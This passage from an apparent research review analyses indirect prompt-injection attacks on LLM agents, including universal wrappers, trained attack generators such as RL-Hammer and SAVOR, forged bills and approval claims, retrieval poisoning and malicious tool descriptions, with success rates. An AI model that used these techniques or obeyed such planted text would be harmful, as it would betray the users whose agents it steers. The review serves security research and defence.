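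In the Gemini 2.5 Flash row, success was 1.7% when the test stayed in Banking with one goal and 55.8% when it moved to other suites with other goals, though the second test should be harder. The most likely reason is that the fixed Banking goal was difficult to achieve on that model and several of the eight mixed goals were not. Differences between goals can evidently outweigh the effect of moving to a new domain, and eight pairs are too few to average them out.

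The attacks in the mixed test were also conspicuous. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed only 6.7% of the users' tasks, compared with 50% without an attack. On GPT-4o mini, completion fell from 75% to 37.5%. A user whose task isn't completed is more likely to look into what the agent did instead.

It is also unclear how much the suffixes contributed. Chen and colleagues describe the text before the suffix as AgentDojo's plain instruction template, but the template they print is the "important message", which includes the user's name and the model's. On the full benchmark, that message without any suffix succeeded in 20.2% of cases on GPT-4.1 nano, almost the same as the 20.0% in the table. The cases differ, so the match may be a coincidence. Running the template alone on the same eight pairs would show how much of the success came from the learned suffix and how much from the template's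 wording, which a person wrote in 2024.

In the same study, one recurring suffix worked on 70 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs (7.4%) with Gemini 2.5 Flash, its best result on any model. Suffixes trained separately for each pair worked on 58.0% of pairs with that model. This is a much larger advantage for tailored texts than Hofer and colleagues found, but the tailored attack also had up to 260 tries at each pair and used the results to improve later tries. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from knowing the task. The important message alone, which is also a fixed text, worked on about 224 pairs, more than the recurring suffix did.

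These results don't cover models that write a new attack text for each target. Such models can succeed on unseen tasks and domains even when no single text does. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that models trained to attack one part of a different benchmark also succeeded in all four AgentDojo suites.

### What a universal attacker still has to know

"Universal" describes the wrapper, and the goal inside it can still require inside information. The attacker can choose some details of a goal, such as the address that should receive stolen data, but others are specific to the victim's environment. The tests by Hofer and colleagues include the file-deletion goal mentioned earlier, and the benchmark supplies the correct ID number even to the universal attacker. Success on such a goal shows that the wrapper works on an unfamiliar request, but not that a stranger could have written the whole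 text.

A stricter test would score the two kinds of goal separately, or replace each ID with a description and let the agent look up the file. The difference in success would show how much knowing the victim's details helps the attacker. The published averages combine both kinds of goal, so they don't show this.

The attacker also needs access to the target's model, but not to the victim. TAP relied on seeing how the target responded on the 18 training pairs, including its tool calls. An attacker can get similar feedback by setting up an agent on the same model and inventing requests for it. These practice cases have to resemble the real one, and the zero on Travel suggests that for GPT-5 the resemblance may have to be fairly close.

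Hofer argues that an attacker could in principle do without the tool definitions and call formats that every attacker in the study had. An attacker who knows only that the target is a banking assistant could train on many invented ones with different tools and prompts, so that the wrapper learns to use whatever the real agent's input contains. The Travel result on Qwen3-4B is consistent with this argument, but the experiments did not vary the tool-call format or hide the tool definitions from the attacker. Hofer also expects a tradeoff, because a wrapper that has to work across more kinds of variation may succeed less often in any one setting.

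## Reusing an attack method on unseen tools and goals

An attacker can avoid that tradeoff by reusing a method instead of a text. The method is a generator, a language model that writes a new text for each target. The generator may have been trained to write these texts, or it may use stored notes on what worked before. A generator transfers if its texts work on targets that were not used to prepare it, even if no single text works on all of them.

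In the earlier notation, a universal attack is one fixed text a, or one fixed wrapper. A generator is a function G that takes information z about a target and returns a text, a = G(z). Training shapes G, and the attacker must know z for each new target.

A target can therefore be new to the generator even when the attacker knows a lot about it. Suppose researchers train a generator on email agents and test it on a calendar agent, and z includes the user's exact request and a description of the calendar tool. Success would show that the attacker doesn't need training on calendar agents, but an attacker who hasn't seen the request might do worse.

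### RL-Hammer, which starts from the goal alone

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) introduces RL-Hammer, which comes close to a universal attack because its z is only the attack goal. A small open model rewrites a goal, such as unlocking the user's front door, as an injection. During training, it is rewarded whenever the target model makes the intended tool call with the right parameters.

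Wen and colleagues trained an attacking model on 310 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark and tested it on 100 others. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 0% before training and 98% after. Versions trained against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 72% and 77% on those models, respectively.

The trained model often learned to add the same opening and closing sentences to every goal. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then discard the model and reuse the sentences. In that case, the sentences work as a universal wrapper, and the model's success on new cases is evidence that the wrapper is reusable rather than that the model can adapt its attacks.

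The high rates also come from test cases that resemble the training set. The split separates individual cases, so the same goal could appear in both the training and test sets with different user tasks. In the test by Chen and colleagues described above, RL-Hammer trained only on Banking failed on every pair from another suite. It also fails against newer models. *Climbing the Hill* trained it against two GPT-5.6 models and recorded a 0.0% success rate on both. Researchers still use it to test defenses, as *Heads of Security* did in October 2026 with 310 training cases and 100 held-out goals.

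### SAVOR, which learns in advance and tries once

In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (August 2026) gave their generator far more information about each target but only one try. They reason that a real attacker may plant a text that an agent reads once, and never learn the result. Their method, SAVOR, does all its learning before that one try.

SAVOR first collects records of attacks on a set of training tools. A language model turns the records into short notes of general advice, grouped by the type of agent and the topic of the goal. Trials on a second set of tools show which notes work best, and the researchers then freeze the notes. For each test case, a model reads the relevant notes and writes one attack text, and the target agent runs once. The researchers do not use test results to revise the notes, and the model that writes the text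 never sees those results.

| Information | Available in training | Available when writing the test text |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request and the agent's public role | Yes | Yes |
| Name and description of the tool the attacker wants called | Yes | Yes |
| The attack goal | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's steps | For failed attacks | No |
| Whether attacks succeeded | Yes | No |

Hou and colleagues call this setting "target-metadata-visible". Their attacker cannot see inside the agent, but knows what the user asked for and which tool to target. An outsider might learn the tool's description from public documentation, but would find it much harder to learn the user's exact request.

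The first benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), has ten agents in different fields. An attack succeeds if the agent calls a particular "attacker tool". The researchers divided 400 of these tools into 320 for training, 40 for validation and 40 for testing, with five cases per tool, so every test case targets a tool that no training attack had used.

Hou and colleagues also built a second benchmark, OpenClaw-IPI, in which tools actually run and an attack counts only if the execution record confirms it. It holds out attack goals instead of tools. Training uses 24 families of goals, while validation and testing use three new families each. Two of the three tools in the test also appear in training, so this benchmark mostly tests attacks with new goals and familiar tools.

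The success rates below are averages over two defenses that change only the agent's prompt.

| Benchmark | Target model | SAVOR | Strongest earlier attack | Fixed template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.3% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| ASB | Qwen3.5-Flash | 57.8% | 52.3% | 28.3% |
| ASB | GPT-5.4-mini | 56.5% | 53.3% | 47.0% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.5% | 75.0% | 41.7% |
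| OpenClaw-IPI | Qwen3.5-Flash | 60.8% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| OpenClaw-IPI | GPT-5.4-mini | 49.2% | 46.7% | 38.3% |

SAVOR's success rate was 2.5 to 11.8 percentage points higher than that of the strongest earlier attack, even though two of the attacks it was compared with had five tries at each test case. The largest difference is 47 extra successes in 400 runs, but the smallest is only three in 120. Hou and colleagues ran each condition once and advise treating the smallest difference as a tie.

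Averaged over the three models, SAVOR beat the fixed template by 23.1 points on ASB and 28.6 on OpenClaw-IPI. Hou and colleagues describe this as the gain over the same injection channel without learned strategies. But SAVOR's writer has also read the user's request, while the template doesn't adapt to the case, so some of the gain may come from knowing the request rather than from the learned strategies.

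With the same notes, target model and defense, SAVOR succeeded in 84.5% of cases on the test tools, which were absent from training, and 74.1% on the training tools. The test tools may just have been easier to attack, but there is no sign that unfamiliarity lowered the success rate. The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of work, because the test tools belonged to agents and topics that training had covered. ASB also favors attackers, because its released code makes the attacker's tool available at every stage of the agent's work and repeats the planted text in every tool result except the last.

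One of SAVOR's tests measures how much an attacker loses by not knowing which defense the agent uses. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ASB, attacks using notes learned under one defense succeeded 72.5% of the time under the other, compared with 76.0% for notes learned under the right one, a transfer ratio of 0.95. On OpenClaw-IPI, the rates were 68.3% and 83.3%, a ratio of 0.82. The OpenClaw-IPI gap is nine of 60 cases, and the transferred notes only matched the strongest earlier attack there.

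### What stored notes add

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what notes contribute by running the same attacker with a full set of notes and with an empty one. The attacker is a team of 16 agents that share findings as they search for an attack text. They tested it on 100 invented scenarios in which the goal is a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Unlike SAVOR, the team sees how the target responds to each draft.

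The table gives the share of scenarios in which the team broke Gemini 3.8 Flash within 150 tries.

| Attacking model | No notes | Prepared notes, frozen | No notes at first, updated during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

Prepared notes tripled the weaker attacker's success but raised the stronger attacker's by only one point. The notes came from repeated runs of the evaluation on an older Gemini model, so they may reflect the same scenarios as the test, which should have made them more useful to both attackers.

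The stronger attacker probably rediscovers the same strategies within 150 tries. If so, prepared notes would matter more to an attacker who gets only one try, as in SAVOR. No experiment has compared full and empty notes for a strong attacker with a single try.

Both attackers did best when they could add to their notes during the test, because what worked on one scenario helped with later ones. Learning from test cases means the test is no longer held out. But someone who targets many agents built on the same model could learn this way without knowing more about any one victim's environment.

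### Attackers trained against GPT-5.6

SAVOR's targets were mostly small, inexpensive models. *Climbing the Hill*, from September 2026, tested trained generators on tougher ones. The researchers trained its attacker, an open model with 4 billion parameters, against a series of increasingly resistant OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6-Luna in one version and the more resistant GPT-5.6-Terra in another.

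The researchers trained the attackers only on the GitHub section of AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 cases that also covers daily life and shopping. They then tested the attackers on all of AgentDyn and on AgentDojo, with ten texts per case. The first figure in each cell is the success rate of a single text, and the second is the share of cases in which at least one of the ten worked.

| Test cases | Luna attacker against Luna | Terra attacker against Terra |
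|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, GitHub (used in training) | 75.7% / 92.8% | 29.2% / 58.3% |
| AgentDyn, daily life | 74.4% / 90.0% | 17.9% / 45.0% |
| AgentDyn, shopping | 47.8% / 79.4% | 7.9% / 31.7% |
| AgentDojo, all four suites | 41.7% / 72.5% | 10.4% / 29.9% |

The same model without training scored zero against both targets on AgentDojo, even with ten texts per case, and so did a fixed template. The trained attackers must therefore have learned something that carries over to other tasks, tools and data.

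The headline figures for AgentDyn slightly overstate success on unseen cases because they include the GitHub cases used in training. The Terra attacker's reported success rates are 18.3% per text and 45.0% over ten texts. Without the GitHub cases, they work out to about 13% and 39%.

Transfer to AgentDojo was also very uneven. The Terra attacker's texts succeeded 57.1% of the time in Slack but only 3.4% to 8.1% in the other three suites. Slack makes up 11% of the cases but accounted for about 61% of the successes. (The study reports 629 AgentDojo cases, but its overall rates match its suite rates only with the 949 cases of the later version.) Outside Slack, the success rate per text was about 4.5%. Hofer and colleagues also found Slack the easiest suite to attack, so its high rate doesn't necessarily mean that it resembles the GitHub training cases.

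Before it writes, this attacker receives detailed information about each target: the user's exact request, the attack goal and a description of where the text will appear. In the one case for which the study prints the generated texts, all the trained attackers referred to the user's request. Those trained against models that were harder to attack presented the attack goal as a step in the user's task, which is hard to do without some idea of what that task is.

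The results therefore don't show what an attacker could achieve without knowing the user's request. Researchers could test this with the existing attackers, without training them further, by running them on the same cases with the request left blank, replaced by a vague description such as "a coding task", or swapped for another user's request. The drop in success would measure how much knowing the request helps this kind of attacker.

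### Stronger writers gain most when they know least

The quality of the model writing the attack matters more when that model has less information. In the comparison by Hofer and colleagues, writing attacks with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini multiplied single-task success by 1.2 against Qwen3-4B and 1.6 against GPT-5. It multiplied the success of universal attacks by 4.2 and 11.8, respectively.

The factor of 11.8 is imprecise, because GPT-5 mini's universal attack succeeded only about eight times in 1,920 runs against GPT-5. The factor of 4.2 is more precise, because the weaker writer had about 200 successes, and it shows a difference in the same direction. Unlike a text written for one known conversation, a text for many unknown ones can't rely on a particular conversation's details, so it needs an idea that works in all of them.

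The experiments by Kurakin and colleagues fit this pattern, though they concern an attacker's past experience rather than its knowledge of the task. The weaker attacker needed prepared notes, but the stronger one did not. When both had notes, the stronger attacker still did better. Across seven target models, the weakest attacker broke 58% of scenarios on average and the strongest broke 77%. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant target, the strongest attacker broke 13%, and no other attacker broke more than 4%.

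However, the models' ranking doesn't follow their general capability in every setting. Hou and colleagues kept SAVOR's selected strategies and changed only the model that wrote the texts. On ASB, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 84.5% and GPT-5.4-mini 63.0%. On OpenClaw-IPI, GPT-5.4-mini led by 88.3% to 81.7%, a difference of only four cases.

### The same persuasion in different domains

In the AgentBeats Security Arena, a competition held in March and April 2026, teams developed attackers and defenders on ten public scenarios, and the organizers then scored them on 21 others. All the attackers and defenders ran on one open model, gpt-oss-20b. The defenders made decisions, such as whether to approve an expense claim. An attacker had up to ten rounds against each defender and could see that defender's earlier replies.

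Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, an article by the competition's organizers, sorted 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters by their rhetoric. Four of the clusters contained 664 attacks (46%), which together won in 14 of the 21 scenarios. The attacks in one of these four clusters claim that somebody has already approved the request. This approach worked on an expense-clerk agent and on an agent that reorders industrial supplies. The wording varied by domain, so a generator could reuse the idea where a fixed text would look out of place. The attacks in each of the other six clusters won in only one scenario.

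The 46% is a share of successes, so it doesn't measure how often the method works when tried. A line of persuasion could win in many scenarios because it works well or because most attackers tried it often, and we can't tell which from the winning texts alone. The collection is also selective, since its clusters cover fewer than half of the 3,439 attacker wins reported in *Adaptive Adversaries*, the paper on the competition (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026).

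The attackers also relied heavily on feedback, at least in a separate test that Jain and colleagues ran with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 21 scenarios. Although the attackers knew the goal and a range of persuasive techniques, three of 945 attacks succeeded in the first round, compared with 108 by the fifteenth. In a smaller experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of tries but no memory of them won none.

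Two teams' results suggest that an attacker that chooses from general techniques copes better with unfamiliar targets than one that relies on classifying the scenario. One team's attacker classified each scenario and then passed it to a specialized text builder. The other team's attacker skipped classification and chose among general techniques as it went. When scoring moved from the public scenarios to the held-out ones, the first team fell at least 13 places and the second rose at least 13. Lambda credits the attacker designs, but two teams are thin evidence, and each had also built a defender, which may have affected its ranking.

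SAVOR also sorts its targets into categories before it writes, and it did well on unseen tools. It may have done better because its test tools fell into categories it already had notes on, while the competition's held-out scenarios often did not match anything the first team had prepared for.

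## Attacks that have to fit the target's own work

Most of the attacks described so far give the agent a new task, such as sending an email the user never asked for. An attacker can instead interfere with the task the agent already has. The attacker's text then has to pass for a normal part of that task, so the attacker seems to need some idea of what the task is. If models are learning to ignore direct orders and attackers have to switch to this kind of text, knowledge of the agent's environment could be becoming more valuable.

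### Orders and forged details

An override tells the agent to drop or postpone its task and do something else, often with a claim of authority or urgency. The attacker has to know what action to ask for but doesn't need to know anything about the user's request.

A task-fitting attack gives the agent something the task calls for, but with false content. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The request doesn't include the amount or the account, so the agent must take both from the bill. A forged line on the bill can add a service charge payable to the attacker. The agent then makes a payment, as the user asked, with the tool the task requires.

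An agent chooses its next action based on the user's request and the material it has read so far. In this kind of attack, the attacker alters an item in that material that a particular decision depends on. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is no longer equivalent to the correct one. The attacker must therefore know which decision the item will inform. Weng and colleagues (May 2026) built 320 test cases of this kind, and the attacks succeeded in 28.8% of them when the agent had no defense. People who knew the user's tasks wrote the attack texts, so that rate applies to a well-informed attacker.

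Some attacks that fit the target's work take very little research. For example, an attacker who sends a bill can expect the recipient to pay it. Vague user requests also help the attacker, because almost any suggestion seems relevant to a vague request. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes planted comments and advertisements that imitate helpful suggestions or system notices, and reports that they were especially effective when the user's request was open-ended, such as a request for a summary.

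An attack on a particular office takes more preparation. In *ClawSafety* (2026), a planted email needed a plausible sender and had to match the user's current task and the contents of the workspace. The attack in *AgentLAB* (2026) needs the most knowledge. The attacker breaks the user's task and their own goal into tool calls and invents plausible steps to connect them, so they must know what the user asked for.

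### What worked on GPT-5

Hofer and colleagues found that overrides often worked on Qwen3-4B but mostly failed on GPT-5. Some overrides contained a fake end to the tool's output, and others were written as messages from system administrators or as machine-readable metadata. The search often found a generic override that worked within its first one or two candidates.

GPT-5 usually carried on with the user's task instead of following the planted text. The texts that succeeded against it looked like expected document content or a required step. In one case, the agent was reading a bill, and the planted text was disguised as its payment instructions. GPT-5 said the account number looked unusual and asked for confirmation, but still included the attacker's details in its plan. In another case, the user wanted a calendar event. The planted text said the calendar would reject changes until the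 agent deleted a certain file, and GPT-5 complied.

An attacker needs to know more to write the first of these texts than the second. The fake payment instructions only make sense if the agent is handling a bill. A claim that some step has to come first can be attached to almost any task, including one the attacker has never seen. Hofer and colleagues don't report how many successful attacks used each kind of text, so we can't tell how often an attack on GPT-5 depended on knowing the task.

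GPT-5 also often asked for more details instead of acting, even when the planted text told it to ask no questions and assume reasonable defaults. The attacker isn't there to answer, so the attack ends there. When a model is cautious, it is therefore more important for the attacker to supply every detail an action requires, including any found only in the victim's records.

### Attackers who know what their role would know

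A real attacker is often someone who deals with the victim and knows some of the agent's environment. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark around such people. Its attackers are legitimate participants in the agent's environment and can write only where their role allows.

| Environment | The agent's job | Attackers | Cases | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Internal assistant at a company | Vendors, partners and clients | 28 | 14.8% |
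| DevOps | Maintaining an open-source code repository | Outside contributors | 31 | 23.4% |
| Marketplace | Resolving disputes between buyers and sellers | Buyers and sellers | 31 | 12.7% |
| All | | | 90 | 17.0% |

The attackers know what is public about how the environment works and which decisions their documents are likely to inform. They don't know the user's exact request, internal records their role can't access, or other participants' private information. They plant the text before the agent starts and get no feedback.

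All the attacks are what Zhang and colleagues call task tampering, which corrupts a decision that the user's task already requires. In one case, a buyer's evidence lists a refund of $1,074.99, but the platform's order record authorizes $899.99. Each user request names the source the agent should rely on, in this case the order record. This makes clear that the buyer has no authority over the amount, but it also gives the agent a reminder that real users might leave out.

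An attacker may already know useful details because of their role in a transaction. In one case, the attacker is the seller of a used camera, who stands to lose $2,799.99. According to the case's specification, the seller knows that the buyer has submitted test results, how professionals test cameras, and what the public dispute rules are. A plain order to deny the refund failed on all five models tested, but a fabricated service-center report that the camera met its specifications succeeded on three. Inventing the report required knowledge of cameras but no access to the platform's records.

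However, the limits on the attacker's knowledge may be looser than they sound. Some of the attack texts in this case quote details from the buyer's test report, such as the exact frame rate. A seller would know these details only if the platform shows each side the other's evidence.

#### Orders compared with false claims

For each case, Zhang and colleagues kept the attacker, the request and the harmful outcome fixed and changed how the planted text argued for that outcome. They used six kinds of argument, with up to three texts of each kind, plus one text that combined several. They ran each of the resulting 1,433 attacks once on each of five models: GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some arguments didn't suit every case, so the last column below covers only the 37 cases that have all six.

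| What the planted text does | In the refund dispute | ASR, all cases | ASR, 37 matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders an outcome | Demands the higher refund | 15.0% | 9.4% |
| Invents a rule | Cites a policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 15.0% |
| Invents a consequence | Warns that a lower refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Misstates the options | Says the system can't process a lower amount | 19.0% | 17.6% |
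| Reinterprets a figure | Says the listed price leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 12.5% |
| Misstates the facts | Gives a false authorized total | 18.6% | 21.8% |
| Combines several of these | | 21.8% | 21.1% |

Orders were among the weaker approaches, but over all cases only the invented rules did clearly better than orders, by 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 10.4). On the 37 matched cases, false facts succeeded more than twice as often as orders, but with so few cases, much of that difference could be due to chance.

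The orders are the benchmark's nearest equivalent to overrides, but they were written with the same knowledge of the case as the false claims. The comparison therefore shows how an attacker with a given amount of knowledge should use it. Measuring how much the knowledge itself helps would require texts by someone who knew nothing about the case, which the benchmark doesn't include.

A defense that detects and removes suspicious text made the differences much larger. It cut the success rate of orders to 2.4% but left false facts at 12.1% and reinterpreted figures at 9.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 also recognized orders more readily. When Sonnet 4.5 considered and rejected an order, it called the text manipulative 69% of the time, a higher share than for any other kind of text. A defense that restricts which tools the agent may use only lowered the success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%, because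 these attacks mostly use tools that the task needs.

Zhang and colleagues paired each attack with a request that leads the agent to the decision the attacker wanted to influence, so the 17.0% success rate applies only to runs that reach that decision. If only half of real requests led to it, the attacker's overall success rate would be about 8.5%.

### TopicAttack and the document it needs

*TopicAttack* (2025) introduces a method for attackers who know nothing about the application, including the model, the system prompt, the defenses and the user's request. To make the planted instruction less abrupt, a language model writes a fake five-turn conversation between a user and an assistant that starts on the document's topic and gradually moves to the instruction.

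To write that conversation, the model receives the attack goal and the text of the document that will carry the attack. The attacker therefore needs to know this one part of the agent's environment, which hints at the agent's task because a document usually relates to the request that leads an agent to open it. Attackers who plant text in their own web page or email already have this text, but an attacker who wants to add text to someone else's document must be able to read it first.

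The study tested agents on 510 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, in which the attacker wants the agent to call a harmful tool. The table gives the results without defenses.

| Model | Plain instruction | Best earlier attack | TopicAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 85.9% | 87.6% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o | 66.3% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 55.7% | 78.6% |

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing the document. In the version for agents, the fake conversation also gradually gives the assistant permission to carry out the attacker's instruction, which could be persuasive whatever the topic. The study has no ablation in which the writer is given an unrelated document, so its results don't separate the two effects.

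TopicAttack's lead over the plain instruction grew from 11 points to 22 and then 28 as the plain instruction became less effective. This growth doesn't by itself show that fitting the context matters more on resistant models, because the plain instruction already succeeded 86% of the time where the lead was smallest, which left at most 14 points to gain. As a share of the cases where the plain instruction failed, the gain shrank from 79% to 66% and then 57%.

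### Does robustness make knowledge more valuable?

The claim that an attacker must know the agent's task assumes that robust models can be manipulated only by text that fits the task, and that only someone who knows the task can write such text.

A fair amount of evidence supports the first assumption, including the GPT-5 result. In the tests on six recent models described earlier, attacks that aimed for a wrong result close to the user's task succeeded more often than attacks with a fixed goal. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that, in the company's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than simple overrides. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) had to change an older test because models trained for alignment used an attention-grabbing opening in the test's planted texts to recognize an injection.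 The paper removed that opening and rewrote the surrounding documents to match the user's task.

The results from Zhang and colleagues support the same conclusion when broken down by model. The table below pools their five kinds of false claim and lists the models from least to most resistant to orders.

| Model | Orders | False claims | Claims ÷ orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 24.4% | 22.2% | 0.91 |
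| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 21.3% | 1.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.4% | 17.6% | 1.32 |
| GLM-5 | 12.2% | 12.8% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.6% | 11.8% | 1.55 |

False claims had the largest relative advantage on the most resistant model and none on the least resistant, though GLM-5 does not fit this pattern. Chance could also explain part of the trend, because a model that resisted a few orders by luck would move down the table and have a higher ratio.

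The second assumption is much weaker. Hofer and colleagues found that universal attacks did as well on GPT-5 as attacks tailored to the exact task, although the universal attacks never succeeded in the held-out Travel suite. Entrants in Dziemian and colleagues' competition also found templates that worked across many scenarios.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that generic text can still work. Its planted texts are meant to make a web-browsing agent click a button or link to the attacker's site. With no reference to the user's request, the texts succeeded in 13% of 630 cases on GPT-5, the most robust of the six models tested. A click is, however, easier to obtain than a bank transfer. Across all six models, texts that told the agent to ignore its instructions succeeded in about 15% of runs,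 while texts with a fabricated chain of reasoning succeeded in about 30%. An attacker can therefore switch from plain overrides to a more effective method without learning anything about the target.

Korgul and colleagues also came closest to testing the whole claim, by comparing generic and tailored wording on the same cases for two of the tasks. The tailored versions changed at most a fifth of the text, for example by replacing "the content" with the details of a meeting. Across the six models, tailoring raised the number of successful attacks from 21 to 74 out of 420. On DeepSeek-R1, the least robust model, successes rose from 11 to 22 out of 70, and on GPT-5 they rose from one to two. If knowledge helped more against robust models, GPT-5 should have shown one of the larger gains.

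That is weak evidence against the claim, since a difference of one success could easily be chance. The baseline is also puzzling, because Korgul and colleagues describe these two tasks as the most vulnerable in their benchmark, yet the generic texts succeeded in only 5% of runs on them, compared with 25% over the whole benchmark. The tailoring was light, and a text that drew on the user's private records might have done far better on GPT-5.

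### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would use the same cases for three attackers. The first would know only the attack goal, the second would also know what a vendor or contributor would know from their role, and the third would also have the exact request and the hidden records. The same model should write all the attack texts, with the same number of tries for each attacker, so that skill and effort don't differ. For a given target model, the difference in success rate between the first and second attackers would measure the value of role-level knowledge, and the difference between the second and third would measure the additional value of full knowledge.

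The researchers would repeat this on models of different robustness, measured by how often plain orders succeed on a separate set of cases, which avoids the artifact in the table above. If the claim is right, F − N should grow as models become more robust. They should also report R/F, the transfer ratio for an attacker with role-level knowledge, because all the differences shrink when few attacks of any kind succeed. If R stays close to F even on the most robust models, keeping requests and records secret gives little protection against a dishonest vendor.

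The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues would be a good starting point, because it already specifies the request, the hidden records and the attacker's knowledge for every case. It would need texts for the other two attackers, and probably more cases. If role-level attacks succeed 11% of the time, as they did on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and full knowledge raises that rate by half, an experiment would need about 600 independent cases per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the same cases for every attacker would reduce that number, but 90 may still be too few.

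Tests should also pair each text with several plausible requests, not just one chosen to lead the agent to the decision the text targets. Unlike an attacker with full knowledge, a vendor has to guess which decision the agent is about to make, so the results should include cases where the vendor guesses wrong.

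## Where the text enters the agent

A vendor who guesses the wrong decision can still expect the agent to read the document. Many outsiders can't count on that. Their chance of success is the product of two factors:

P(success) = P(the agent reads the text) × P(the agent acts on it, once it has read it).

Nearly all the rates reported so far estimate only the second factor, because tests such as AgentDojo ensure that the planted text reaches the agent. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments that did the same. In one, the user asked about the newest email, which contained the planted text. Another required the user's request to contain special trigger words.

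### Getting retrieved

An agent with a large document collection can't read all of it. A common design relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the user's query with every document and passes only the closest matches to the language model. A document d therefore reaches the model for a query q only if

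sim(E(q), E(d)) is among the K highest values in the collection,

where E is the embedding model and sim measures how close two lists are. The planted text competes with every genuine document on the subject. The outcome depends on the query, the embedding model and the rival documents, and an outsider may know none of them.

In January 2026, Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 standard collections, retrieving the top five texts for each query. Planted instructions without special preparation never ranked in the top five for natural queries. With a short added passage tuned to one known query, they did so almost every time, across eight embedding models. The attacker could not see the rival documents but knew the query and could submit texts to the embedding model. In an end-to-end test, a user asked an ordinary question on a subject that many genuine emails covered, and one email prepared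 this way made a group of GPT-4o agents leak server login keys in about 80% of trials.

This attacker needed to know the query but not the rival documents. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) calls advance knowledge of the query a strong assumption. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) tested attacks without it, tuning passages on 25,000 sample queries for MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages, and then trying them on about 7,000 other queries. A single planted passage reached the top ten results for none of the new queries, while planting a hundred put at least one in the top ten for 5% to 20% of them with most embedding models.

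MS MARCO is also one of the 11 collections Chang and colleagues used. On this collection, a single planted item was almost certain to be retrieved when the attacker knew the query, but had no chance when the attacker knew only what queries in general look like. The two studies tuned their texts differently, so the comparison is inexact, but few other facts about a target matter as much as the query.

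An attacker can cheaply prepare texts for many guesses at the query. Chang and colleagues put the cost at as little as $0.21 per query on OpenAI's embedding models, so a hundred guesses would cost about $21. Planting a hundred items where the agent will search may be harder.

Some embedding models are far easier to fool than others. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (2023), ten planted passages were enough to mislead Contriever, an open model, on more than 90% of queries. Other models required up to 500 passages before the rate passed 50%. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tested attacks built from the documents alone, with no sample queries, and found a top-20 success rate above 80% against two Contriever models on two small collections. An attacker who knows that the target uses an easily fooled model may not need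 to know the query.

### Getting a tool chosen

In agents with large tool libraries, a retriever often shortlists the tools whose descriptions best match the request, and the language model then picks one. Anyone who publishes a tool also writes its description, and can try to word it so that the retriever shortlists the tool and the model picks it.

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this attack called ToolHijacker. The attacker chooses a task, such as checking the weather, and wants agents to pick the malicious tool whenever a user asks for that task. The attacker doesn't know how users will word the request, which tools will compete, how long the shortlist is, or which retriever and language model the agent runs on. The attacker also can't query the target.

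The attacker replaces these unknowns with five invented requests, each with four rival tools, and their own language model. Shi and colleagues tested the finished descriptions on 100 other wordings of each task. They used seven tasks with a library of 199 tools and seven with a library of 9,650.

The main version of the malicious tool made the five-tool shortlist 100% of the time in the small library and 95% in the large one. The eight target models then chose it in 83% to 99.7% of all requests in the small library and 78% to 93% in the large one. For GPT-4o, the rates were 96% and 85%. Handwritten injections in a tool description did much worse, reaching at most 32% on GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues say this is because the retriever was unlikely to shortlist them.

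In a follow-up test on a single task, the attack succeeded 92% of the time with just one stand-in request. A second version, which tunes individual tokens, succeeded 32% of the time with one stand-in request and 98% with seven. Both versions made the shortlist every time, so the extra requests helped only with the language model's choice.

These results suggest that an attacker needs to know the subject of a request but not its wording. The test may overstate the attacker's success, because language models helped write both the stand-in requests and the test requests, and real users may word things less predictably. The rates also apply only when the malicious tool is already in the library and the user asks for the chosen task. An attacker who will accept any victim can pick a popular task and wait, but one who wants to manipulate a particular person's agent has to know what that person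 is likely to ask for.

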